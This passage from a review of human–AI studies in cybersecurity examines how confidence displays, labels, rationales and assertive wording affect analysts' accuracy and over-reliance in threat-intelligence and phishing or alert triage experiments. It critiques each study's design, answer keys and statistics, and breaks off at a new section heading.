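| Cohen and colleagues | Two cybersecurity experts | Time spent working with the classifier | Not reported | Not reported | Detection accuracy over time |

### Advice from a person or an AI

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes advisories that rate how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. Its staff score each flaw on ten questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker needs a password, and add up the points. A total of 10–18 means low likelihood, 19–27 medium and 28–38 high.

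Van Gerwen and colleagues chose eight advisories that the NCSC had raised from medium to high as new intelligence arrived. This let them present each advisory with only the early intelligence, when the correct rating was medium, or with the later updates, when it was high. They removed the official rating and anything that would reveal it, then added a recommendation of "medium" or "high". Half the recommendations matched the NCSC's rating, and the other half were deliberately wrong.

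Each recommendation came from one of two invented sources. "A. Milliband" was a senior human analyst with over 15 years of experience, and "HackHunter" was an established machine-learning algorithm with "high accuracy scores". HackHunter's description is the experiment's closest equivalent to tool confidence, but it was the same for every item, so it couldn't help anyone spot the wrong recommendations.

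The participants were computer science master's students at two universities. About half had some security experience, mostly from university courses, and all had about three hours of teaching on the task the day before the experiment. Each student judged eight advisories, for 456 judgements in total.

The students disagreed with advice from the AI more often than with advice from the human expert. The odds of disagreement were 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). At that ratio, a student who would reject 40% of the human's recommendations would reject about 56% of the AI's.

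Security experience had the opposite effect and roughly halved the odds of disagreement, whichever source the advice came from. Experience with machine learning made no detectable difference. The security result is surprising because some earlier research suggests that people who know a subject rely on their own knowledge and give less weight to an algorithm.

Van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that experience had a different effect on agreement with right and wrong recommendations. The experienced students seem to have accepted more of both, rather than agreeing more because they recognised good advice. However, the experiment was small enough to miss a modest difference. The 456 judgements came from 29 people with security experience and 28 without, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

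The paper doesn't report the students' accuracy, but its regression gives a rough upper limit. If half the advice is wrong and everyone who disagrees picks the other level, then

accuracy = 0.5 + (share of wrong advice rejected − share of right advice rejected) / 2

The odds that students disagreed with advice were only 1.42 times as high when it was wrong as when it was right, and this difference was not statistically significant. That ratio implies a gap of at most nine percentage points between the two rejection rates. Accuracy, measured against the NCSC's ratings, was therefore probably no higher than about 54%, although the upper end of the confidence interval would allow 59%. Because these students could barely tell good advice from bad, the experiment is better evidence of how novices respond to a source than of how skilled analysts weigh a tool's output against their own reading.

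Van Gerwen and colleagues also asked the students how biased each report and recommendation seemed, using four questions with answers from 1 to 5. Whether the source was a human or an AI changed the average by only 0.005 points, after accounting for other factors, while disagreeing with the advice raised it by 0.58 points. Because an ordinary test may find no difference when there is too little data, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference beyond a chosen margin. They took their margin, a ratio of 0.8, from the rules for comparing medicines. The students saw the human and the AI as equally biased, within that margin.

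The students rejected more of the AI's advice without rating it as more biased, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour. An experiment on confidence displays should record what analysts do with each identification as well as what they think of the tool.

However, the main result has a serious problem. In the published design table, the human expert always recommends "medium" and the AI always recommends "high", whether the report is medium-risk or high-risk. The students may have been reluctant to choose "high", whoever recommended it. The table's heading refers to the first of the experiment's two runs. Unless the second run used other combinations, nobody can separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the advice itself.

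An earlier experiment by C. E. Whyte gives some independent support for a label effect. Van Gerwen and colleagues report that military professionals and workshop participants in its cyber-conflict scenario were averse to algorithmic intelligence unless they believed that people were in the loop, even though the information was the same. This makes it more plausible that a label such as "AI" or "analyst-reviewed" changes how professionals respond to an identification, but neither experiment shows what further effect a number beside that label would have.

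The NCSC advisories are real threat intelligence, so the experiment is more relevant to CTI than most research on AI advice. But rating the risk from a flaw is a different task from deciding whether Copper Heron or Slate Otter carried out an attack. Van Gerwen and colleagues call their experiment a plausibility probe and want professionals to repeat it.

### Labels and reasons beside indicators

Froudakis and colleagues studied a task much closer to the daily work of a CTI team. Their tool, LANCE, helps analysts decide which addresses, domains and file hashes in a threat report are indicators of compromise. Simple pattern-matching software finds every candidate. The language model GPT-4o then processes the report in chunks of about 8,000 characters, labels each candidate as malicious or not, and gives a reason. The chunks overlap by half, so the model often labels the same candidate more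 than once, and LANCE combines the labels by voting.

LANCE highlights malicious indicators in red and harmless ones in green. The analyst can hover over an indicator to read the reason for its label, then accept or change the label. LANCE shows no confidence figure, although one could be calculated from the votes. A domain that the model labelled malicious in every stretch therefore looks the same as one that barely passed the threshold.

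Five PhD students specialising in cybersecurity acted as junior analysts. Two worked independently on each report. For 25 reports, they saw the candidates highlighted in blue, without LANCE's labels or reasons. For another 25, they saw the red and green labels with the reasons. In both cases they had to judge from the report alone, without searching the web.

With LANCE's help, both the average and the median time per report fell by 43%. The assisted reports were slightly easier, which probably explains a little of the drop. They contained 859 different indicators, compared with 915 in the unassisted reports, and a smaller share were domains or web addresses (46% compared with 56%). Those types take more thought because many are harmless, while 709 of the 713 file hashes were malicious. The time per indicator fell by about 39%. The students also seem to have done the unassisted reports first,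 so practice may have sped up the assisted ones.

The instructions also differed. Without assistance, the students had to label every indicator, whereas with it they had to find and correct wrong labels, adding a short comment where necessary. Accepting a label took no work, while changing one took at least a click. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also encourages people to accept the tool's answers. A confidence figure on the same screen might affect analysts less than having LANCE's answer already filled in.

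On the unassisted reports, LANCE's F1 scores were close to the students', 1.9% higher on domains and 3.7% higher on web addresses. On the assisted reports, the students scored higher than they had without help and slightly higher than LANCE alone, which suggests that they caught some of its mistakes.

The answer key makes this result hard to trust. If the students and LANCE agreed on every indicator in a report, their shared labels were treated as correct. If there was any disagreement, a senior analyst with seven years of threat-hunting experience relabelled the whole report. This procedure is reasonable for the unassisted reports, because the students hadn't seen LANCE's labels, so their agreement was some evidence that the labels were right. For the assisted reports, agreement might only mean that the students had accepted the labels LANCE showed them.

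Suppose LANCE marks a harmless domain in red and both students keep that label. If the report has no disputes over other items, it never reaches the senior analyst. The wrong label enters the answer key, and LANCE and both students get credit for it. Over-reliance would therefore raise the scores when everyone accepts the tool's mistake.

This could have happened in many of the reports. Fifteen of the 25 unassisted reports had a dispute, but only nine of the 25 assisted ones did, so the senior analyst never checked the other 16 assisted reports. When Froudakis and colleagues compared language models, they used only the unassisted reports, to avoid favouring the model whose labels the students had seen. They didn't take this precaution when they compared the students' work with and without LANCE.

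The number of disputed reports may have dropped from 15 to nine because the reasons helped the students reach the right answer, or because the students deferred to LANCE. Froudakis and colleagues expected LANCE to do what a good display should do, which is persuade analysts when it was right without changing their minds when it was wrong. The published results can't confirm this because they don't separate the cases where LANCE was right from those where it was wrong. Having a senior analyst relabel the 16 unchecked reports without seeing LANCE's output would answer much of the question.

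LANCE therefore provides fairly good evidence that coloured labels and reasons save time, and weak evidence that they improve accuracy. It can't show which part of the display helped, because the colour, the ready-made answer and the reason all appeared together.

### Evidence for and against a claim

Tang and colleagues tested a tool that judges whether a claim in a threat report is credible, a task even experts find difficult. In an experiment by Ranade and colleagues, cited by van Gerwen and colleagues, cybersecurity experts considered fake threat intelligence from a language model as true as authentic intelligence.

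The tool, LRCTI, condenses a report into a short claim and searches a collection of security texts for evidence. A language model then gives a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The developers multiply this score by 0.7 to correct for overconfidence. If the result is below 50%, or the model lacks enough information, the tool searches again. An initial score of 70%, for example, becomes 49% and triggers another search. Tang and colleagues don't describe showing the confidence score to anyone in their user study.

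Eight university students judged claims from a set of 40, half of them credible, and had three minutes to read the evidence for each. The evidence came from either LRCTI or MUSER, an older tool for detecting fake news. After each judgement, the students rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Evidence from | Students' F1 | Students' precision | Agreement with the tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
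| MUSER | 0.758 | 0.733 | 76.7% |
| LRCTI | 0.815 | 0.812 | 81.6% |

The students did somewhat better with LRCTI's evidence, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if all eight had judged all 40 claims, 20 for each tool, each tool would have only 160 judgements, and the gap in agreement would be about eight judgements. Each claim also appeared with evidence from only one tool, so the claims shown with LRCTI's evidence may have been easier.

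This is the only one of the four studies that asked people how sure they were of each judgement. Tang and colleagues say the students were more confident with LRCTI's evidence, but publish no figures. Confidence and accuracy therefore seem to have risen together, as a designer would want, but average confidence could also have risen because students became surer of their wrong answers. Ruling that out would require the average confidence for right and wrong judgements separately, or at least the individual ratings.

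The study also had no group without evidence, so it can't show whether either tool improved on the students' own judgement. LRCTI alone had an F1 of 0.909 on the full collection of claims, well above the students' 0.815. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of claims and may be based on different ways of averaging F1. Still, the students probably got less from the evidence than the tool did. Showing them the tool's verdict and a well-calibrated confidence figure might have helped, but might also have led them to accept its mistakes.

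This study is useful to CTI teams mainly because it tested retrieved passages as a form of help. Unlike a confidence score, a retrieved passage gives the analyst something from outside the report to check, such as another company's account of the same intrusion.

### Two experts and a learning classifier

Cohen and colleagues had two cybersecurity experts work with a text classifier over a longer period. The experts and the classifier sorted 6,651 messages from an online hackers' forum, looking for signs of professional rather than amateur hackers. They interacted repeatedly so that each could learn from the other.

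Detection became more accurate over time. The experts' concept maps of the threat, which covered hackers' capabilities, intent and behaviour, also improved. This suggests that the experts gained some understanding from the work, which a count of correct labels would not measure.

But two people who work through thousands of messages should get better at the task with or without a classifier. To measure the classifier's contribution, researchers would need similar experts to sort the same messages without it. Many things also influenced the collaboration, including the experts' discussion of categories and the classifier's changing output, so its results don't isolate any effect of confidence figures.

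The study raises the question of how experience with a tool changes the effect of showing its confidence, which the shorter experiments can't answer. Analysts who use a tool for months learn where it tends to fail. They may ignore a confidence score of 90 on threat actors but trust it on file hashes. A student who sees a tool for two hours has little chance to learn this, so a display that works badly in a short experiment could become useful with experience. Experience could also make a display less useful, if analysts stop checking a tool that has been right many times in a row.

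### Deciding what counts as right

Accuracy in CTI is hard to measure because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers independently rated the facts that software had extracted from 25 threat reports as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Their agreement was well above chance but far from perfect, with a Cohen's kappa (giving partial credit for near misses) of 0.67 for ATT&CK techniques, 0.64 for types of object and 0.62 for relationships between objects.

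Some disagreements have no single right answer. Froudakis and colleagues found that LANCE and their senior analyst disagreed about legitimate websites that attackers had taken over. A company that wants to block attacks today may list such a site as malicious, while a team that shares long-lasting indicators may leave it out because the owner could clean it up next week. Researchers running an experiment have to tell analysts what the indicators are for, or they will count sensible answers as errors.

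Errors in the answer key also make a helpful display look less helpful. If a share *e* of the answers in a two-way choice are wrong at random, then

measured gain in accuracy = true gain × (1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a true rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is measured as a rise from 74% to 78%. By the standard formula, an experiment with a correct key requires about 900 independent judgements per group to detect the rise with 80% probability. With the flawed key, it requires about 1,800. A real experiment would need more, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Van Gerwen and colleagues had 228 judgements for each source of advice, from students who judged advice from both sources.

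Recruiting enough professionals is difficult but possible. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which 167 external security analysts worked on suspicious emails.

Researchers would also need to know how analysts perform without AI. *Study survey*, from the German university FAU, asks practitioners to match observations to ATT&CK techniques and measures how consistent and confident they are. If practitioners are often sure of conflicting answers, their confidence is already a poor guide to accuracy before a tool adds its own confidence figure.

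The wording of the confidence question also matters. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe research by Irwin and Mandel with 41 intelligence analysts, in which both experts and non-experts often confused probability with confidence, two concepts that ODNI's standards distinguish. An experiment could avoid this confusion by asking, "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" Researchers could then compare the replies directly with the share of correct answers.

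## Experiments on alert and phishing triage

Triage is easier to study than how analysts read threat reports, because an alert or suspicious email usually needs only one verdict and often has a known right answer. The triage experiments are therefore larger. But only one tested a confidence display as a separate condition, and it had no comparison screen without an explanation. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) still lists an experiment varying confidence indicators as future work.

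Three of the studies have commercial ties. Rajhans (2025) compared ways of explaining alerts in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* while working for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft tested its own product in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Dropzone AI commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of the AI agent Dropzone sells for investigating alerts, according to the company's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit organisation, says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

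### Four ways to explain an alert

Rajhans built a mock security dashboard and asked 24 people to classify 16 alerts each as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Half of the participants were security analysts and half were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each alert came with an AI recommendation. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

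Everyone used four displays, with four alerts for each:

- Confidence only: probability bars, shading and colour gradients on a continuous scale.
- Rationale: two or three sentences that led from an observation to a conclusion.
- Counterfactual explanation: a statement of what would have to differ for the AI's output to change. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some alerts also had sliders for trying out other values.
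- Combined: a confidence bar, with a rationale that participants could open if they wanted it.

| | Confidence only | Rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Answers changed after reading the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants had the lowest accuracy and the lowest workload when they saw only a confidence bar, probably because a bar gives an analyst little to check. Forty-two percent of participants said they glanced at this display but rarely inspected the details. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. The combined display was about as accurate as counterfactuals and took less time and effort.

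The comparison between the rationale alone (71% correct) and the combined display (82%) best shows what a confidence figure might add. The combined display added a confidence bar, and participants got 11 more answers right out of 96 with it. But the combined display also hid the rationale behind a click, so participants may have done better because they read the rationale only when they needed it.

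The experiment can't show whether the confidence display raised or lowered accuracy compared with the recommendation alone, because every recommendation came with an explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right on 65% of the alerts, participants could have got their 65% score by accepting every recommendation.

Four alerts per display is also very few. The gap between the best and worst displays is 17 answers, or less than one alert per person. The paper doesn't report whether the alerts rotated between displays, so the combined display may have had easier alerts.

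Two of the published figures make this a real worry. Participants changed about 22 of their 96 answers with the combined display and about 12 with confidence only. Suppose their first answers were equally good with both, and the 12 changes cancelled out. Then at least 17 of the 22 changes must have been corrections, and at most two can have been new mistakes. That would be a remarkably helpful display. (Rajhans calls these changes "justified", but the definition counts any change of answer.)

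The other figure is F, the result of the main statistical test. It compares the differences between displays with the leftover variation among participants. With four alerts per display, a participant can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and such coarse scores vary a lot by chance. That would normally give an F of about 3 here. Rajhans reports 18.4, and the highest possible value for these results is about 22. One explanation is that nearly everyone got the same alerts right and wrong, in which case it matters a great deal which alerts were shown with which display.

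Rajhans also reports that "trust calibration" rose from 54 out of 100 when only confidence was shown to 78 with the combined display. The score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. Measuring calibration would have required comparing people's trust in right recommendations with their trust in wrong ones. The difference matters because novices sometimes accepted the rationales uncritically, according to the interaction logs.

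The ranking of the four displays is therefore only a reasonable hypothesis for CTI. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while an analyst may spend hours on a threat report. Counterfactuals might work well for background mentions. For example, the tool could state that it would have left out Slate Otter if the sentence had not linked it to the scheduled task, and an analyst could see at once that the tool had misread the comparison. But a counterfactual for each of several dozen identifications would add a lot of reading.

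### Planted errors in Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft's trial is much stronger evidence about how professionals respond to an AI's mistakes. James Bono and colleagues at the company recruited 167 security analysts to sort emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. They started with 93 real emails, 11 of them malicious. Microsoft's AI agent had judged all 93 correctly.

The researchers planted errors to see what analysts do when the agent is wrong. They reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached a plausible reason that it had given for another email. For example, a malicious message that imitated Microsoft 365 got the agent's reason for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

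Each analyst judged 25 emails. Five were malicious, and the agent had flagged four of them and missed one. The other 20 were harmless, and the agent had cleared 19 and wrongly flagged one. The analysts worked in three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and had no help from the agent.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the five flagged emails first, but didn't know that an AI had ordered the queue.
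- The informed group (56 people) had the same order as the blind group, and also saw the agent's verdicts, its reasons and its general accuracy.

Microsoft told the informed group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were right. This is a form of tool confidence, but it gives one figure for each type of verdict instead of one for each email. The figures were calibrated, since four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 harmless ones were right. But they could not be used to rank emails with the same verdict. The malicious email that the agent missed had the same 95% figure as the 19 emails it correctly judged harmless.

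The table shows how often the analysts' judgements matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people would have agreed anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Informed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

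Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. This is consistent with the top half of the table, where the informed group agreed with the agent only six percentage points more often than the control group did. Informed analysts also spent longer on malicious emails, an average of 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but nobody could open an email's files and judge it in two seconds.)

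The conclusion doesn't extend to emails the agent judged harmless. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, the informed group missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Bono also reports this and says analysts were less diligent about emails the agent had cleared. The phrase about rubber-stamping, read alone, could easily suggest the opposite.

Even for malicious verdicts, the evidence against rubber-stamping is weak, because each analyst saw only one harmless email that the agent had wrongly flagged. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be a rise of 25 points.

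The effect of a harmless verdict is clearer, because the researchers made the planted misses from the same collection of malicious emails. Informed analysts caught 88% of these emails when the agent had flagged them, but only 54% when it had cleared them. The control group caught 82% of the flagged emails and 83% of the cleared ones, so the two sets were about equally difficult.

The order of the queue could explain some of that drop. The informed group reached the cleared emails last, when people may have been tired or no longer expecting an attack. The blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates would show how much the order mattered. But Bono published the rates in the table only for the informed and control groups.

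A "harmless" verdict on an email is a bit like a CTI tool failing to label the scheduled task. The phishing analysts at least had to open every email and choose an answer, so over-reliance could be worse in CTI, though nobody has measured this.

### Whether deferring to the agent paid off

Deferring to verdicts of "harmless" also helped the informed group avoid false alarms. Its members correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails given that verdict, compared with 65% in the control group. Whether deference is worthwhile depends on how the benefit of fewer false alarms compares with the harm from missed attacks.

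Take the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, of which 19 really were:

- correct calls gained = 19 × (0.86 − 0.65) = 4.0
- detections lost = 1 × (0.46 − 0.17) = 0.29
- break-even cost ratio = 4.0 / 0.29 ≈ 14

Deference therefore costs more than it gains only if missing a malicious email is about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

The analysts in the trial had good reason to defer. Their accuracy score gave them four points for each malicious email they caught and one for each harmless email they cleared, so deferring had an expected gain of four points and an expected loss of about 1.2. Their pay also depended on speed. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) weights a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and at that ratio the expected gain from deferring would still exceed the expected loss. But a false alarm may require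 only a short follow-up, whereas one stolen password can give an attacker access to a whole company, so for many organisations the ratio is probably well above 14.

The break-even ratio of 14 is also very uncertain. If the two differences vary independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 36. The ratio also depends on the agent's accuracy. It would fall to about 6.5 if one in ten "harmless" verdicts were wrong, and rise to about 72 if only one in 100 were wrong. Both calculations assume that analysts would defer as much as they did in the trial, but they would probably defer more if they knew the agent was 99% accurate.

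The informed group looks better across the whole queue. Its members caught an average of 4.06 of the five malicious emails, nearly the same as the control group's 4.11, because they did slightly better on the flagged emails, which made up for most of what they missed among the cleared ones. The improvement on flagged emails could be due to chance. The informed group raised 3.2 false alarms per queue, compared with 7.1 for the control group, so its overall accuracy was higher, at about 83% compared with 68%.

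The agent alone was right on 23 of the 25 emails (92%). The informed analysts caught about as many malicious emails as the agent did but raised roughly two more false alarms. They improved a lot by following the agent, and would have improved more by following it every time. They could have helped most by catching the one malicious email it wrongly cleared, but seeing its verdict made them less likely to catch it.

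A separate confidence figure for each email might have helped with this if it had ranking value. If the wrongly cleared email had shown 60% and most of the others 97%, analysts would have known where to look. If it had also shown 97%, they might have missed it even more often. The trial did not test either case.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used recorded network traffic to simulate how confidence displays affect triage. They report that a misaligned display greatly increases the number of missed attacks. However, no people took part. The researchers assumed that someone who saw uncorrected confidence figures would escalate an alert only at 0.7 or above, instead of the usual 0.5. A higher threshold automatically produces more misses, so the simulation shows how many more attacks analysts would miss if they behaved this way, but not whether they do.

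### Queue order compared with verdicts and reasons

The trial's main result is an estimate that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they reviewed only the flagged emails, since the product closes the rest automatically. In the experiment, the informed group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated the figure for the shorter queue.

The blind group had no verdicts or reasons, so any improvement in its results must come from the shorter queue. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the queue and 17% to the verdicts and reasons. That corresponds to about 5.6 times as many malicious emails per minute with the queue alone, and 6.5 times with all three.

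Most of the effect arises because removing harmless emails raises the proportion that are malicious. About 12% of the original emails were malicious, so an analyst who opened them at random would find one in every eight or nine. If a perfect agent removes all the harmless ones, every email the analyst opens is malicious. The analyst benefits even without trusting the agent or knowing about it.

The gain is smaller if the agent makes mistakes and attacks are more common. When 20% of emails were malicious and the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. The verdicts and reasons again accounted for 17% of the gain. Across the four scenarios Bono calculated, their share ranged from 13% to 22%.

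The accuracy results for this workflow should also be read with care, because they combine the analysts' answers with the agent's. Bono reports that F1 rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93, with an agent that made no mistakes. Precision had to be 100% in that scenario because the agent had removed every harmless email before the analysts could flag it. With the planted errors, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.77, but the agent alone would have scored 0.80. The analysts' review of its flagged emails raised precision from 0.80 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.70, because analysts rejected some attacks it had correctly flagged.

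This suggests that a CTI team may get more from a tool's confidence scores by using them to sort identifications than by showing them beside each one. But sorting also depends on how well the scores rank the identifications. Microsoft's agent ranked malicious emails almost perfectly, while in Qian's simulated review the top of a ranked list of threat actors was mostly wrong.

### Confident wording as a form of confidence display

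A language model can express confidence in words as well as numbers. An analyst may read "this is a phishing email" as more certain than "this could be phishing", even if the model has no better grounds for the first statement.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, ran two experiments with people who were not security professionals. In one, 34 participants judged three emails alone and three with a chatbot based on Llama 2, an early open model. In the other, 24 people with computer science backgrounds judged records of network traffic, two alone and two with GPT-4. They could question the chatbot before deciding.

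| F1 | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In both tasks, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, unlike the analysts in Microsoft's trial. One likely reason is that the people and the models were about equally good but made different mistakes. The phishing chatbot caught every malicious email but raised many false alarms, while the intrusion chatbot raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks. Microsoft's agent was far more accurate than the analysts, so the analysts had less to add.

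These results come from six emails and four traffic records. Participants in the intrusion experiment also worked alone first, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. Tariq and colleagues varied the order in the phishing experiment.

About half of the phishing chatbot's answers were definite. The odds that people followed an answer were nearly five times as high when it was definite as when it was hedged (regression coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). At that ratio, someone who follows 60% of hedged answers would follow 88% of definite ones. One participant complained that some replies "added up to 'it might be or it might not be'".

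Tariq and colleagues also counted how participants used the advice. In the phishing task, participants corrected 14 wrong answers after good advice, abandoned three right answers after bad advice, and stayed wrong despite good advice eight times. In the intrusion task, they corrected 14 wrong answers, abandoned five right ones, and stayed wrong despite good advice six times. Participants therefore gained more right answers than they lost, but the AI's confident mistakes led them to rely on it too much, and its correct answers with low confidence led them to rely on it too little.

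*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated SOC. Participants worked through alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. They were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone as a reason. When most recommendations sounded confident, participants moved more quickly towards accepting them automatically. More varied confidence seemed to slow this down.

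Early experience also affected how people used the tool. Those who noticed a misleading recommendation near the start often kept checking and overriding the tool, even after it improved, while those who started with a run of correct recommendations often stopped checking. A tool's first few reports could therefore affect how a CTI analyst interprets its confidence figures for some time afterwards.

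Malamas and Koutras give no number of participants and no statistical results. They say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who encountered an early error with people who didn't. Both can be true only if the groups differed solely in what they noticed.

Neither study assigned the wording at random. A model may use definite language mainly when an email is obviously phishing, and people would probably accept that verdict whatever the wording. A proper test would give two groups the same verdict on the same email, with definite language for one group and hedged language for the other. The agreement between the two studies makes an effect of wording plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

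Malamas and Koutras associate high AI confidence with automatic acceptance. If this effect is real, it is a problem for tools like those Qian tested, whose self-reported confidence was almost always high.

### How sure people felt and how often they were right

Most of these experiments measured trust or agreement, not analyst confidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's study measured the confidence of people with SOC and incident response experience. In July and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with either Dropzone's agent or ordinary security tools. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned a series of failed logins to a Microsoft service.

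| | With Dropzone | Without Dropzone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Accuracy, login alert | 85% | 63% |
| Time, storage alert | 58 min | 105 min |
| Time, login alert | 30 min | 78 min |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) defines accuracy as correctly deciding whether the alert needed further action. The gains of 29 and 22 percentage points are large, but they come from only two alerts.

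Both groups felt almost equally sure of their findings. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives average confidence of 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, and takes this as a sign that the AI did not create false assurance. (The article gives higher accuracy for the group without Dropzone, 86% and 81%, which conflicts with the alliance's own figures.)

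The analysts without AI were wrong about a third of the time but still gave nearly the highest possible confidence rating, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy even without AI. Both groups' ratings were so close to the top of the scale that the study could hardly have detected an increase. The study also compared analysts who had the whole product with analysts who didn't have it, so it can't show what any confidence figure or explanation contributed.

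In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people to classify network alerts and state their confidence on a finer scale, from 0 to 100%. Only one participant had used an intrusion detection system before. The tool, also called ContextBuddy, selects the evidence that seems most relevant to an alert and shows how each piece counts for or against each type of attack. It doesn't recommend an answer.

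| | All the evidence | Selected evidence | Switching between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |

Participants were overconfident by about 14 percentage points with all the evidence. With the selected evidence, their confidence rose slightly and their accuracy rose much more, so the two nearly matched. A designer would want this match, but the published averages don't separate confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones.

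When participants could switch between the two views, accuracy fell back to its original level. Tiredness may have contributed, since everyone did this part last. But some participants also said they didn't know which view to follow when the two suggested different answers. So extra detail on request doesn't always help, despite the good result for Rajhans's optional rationale.

The gain in accuracy also depends heavily on one kind of alert. Out of 52 answers, participants got 11 more right with the selected evidence than with all the evidence, and seven of those 11 were for harmless alerts that the AI tended to classify as attacks. Each participant saw only one such alert per condition. None of the 13 participants classified it correctly with all the evidence, and seven did with the selected evidence.

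Smaller or less specialised studies also find that AI help can prevent false alarms and that bad advice does harm. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared 11 master's students who worked alone with 10 who could use any language model. One legitimate email was correctly identified by 18% of those working alone and 88% of those with a model. The groups were too small and too loosely matched to support much beyond this result.

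*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger online experiment with 489 members of the public. Participants received general advice about phishing, accurate advice about the particular email, or automated advice with realistic errors. Specific advice helped more than general advice, but errors in it could reduce people's accuracy. The experiment also measured confidence, so its design would suit CTI. Analysts could read the same threat report with accurate labels, labels with realistic errors, or no labels, and rate how sure they were of each judgement.

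## Experiments outside cybersecurity that vary the confidence display

Neither Rajhans's triage experiment nor the threat intelligence studies compared the same AI advice with and without a confidence figure. Experiments on everyday tasks, such as guessing incomes or naming animals, come much closer to that comparison. Most of their participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to take part online, so these experiments are better evidence of how a confidence display affects judgement than of how much it would help a CTI team.

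### Following the AI at the right moments

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early, often-cited experiment in which 72 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about a real person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own guess and then chose between it and the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

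Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people (for example, "correct 8 times out of 10"). These figures were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100% to include plenty of uncertain cases.

Without the confidence display, participants followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. With the display, they followed it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same happened when they had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI before seeing its answer. The display therefore helped people match their trust to the case, as designers usually hope.

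But showing the AI's confidence didn't make participants' final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to improve on the AI where it was unsure, but the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI in every confidence band. Relying on their own guesses in the uncertain cases therefore didn't help. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers.

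The experiment had only 36 people in each group, so it could have missed a small gain. It still shows that a display can change people's behaviour in the intended way without improving their results.

In a second experiment, nine people saw an explanation instead of a confidence figure. It showed how much each fact had pushed the AI towards its answer. They followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level, and their accuracy didn't improve. Nine people are too few to say much about explanations in general.

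### What the analyst has to add

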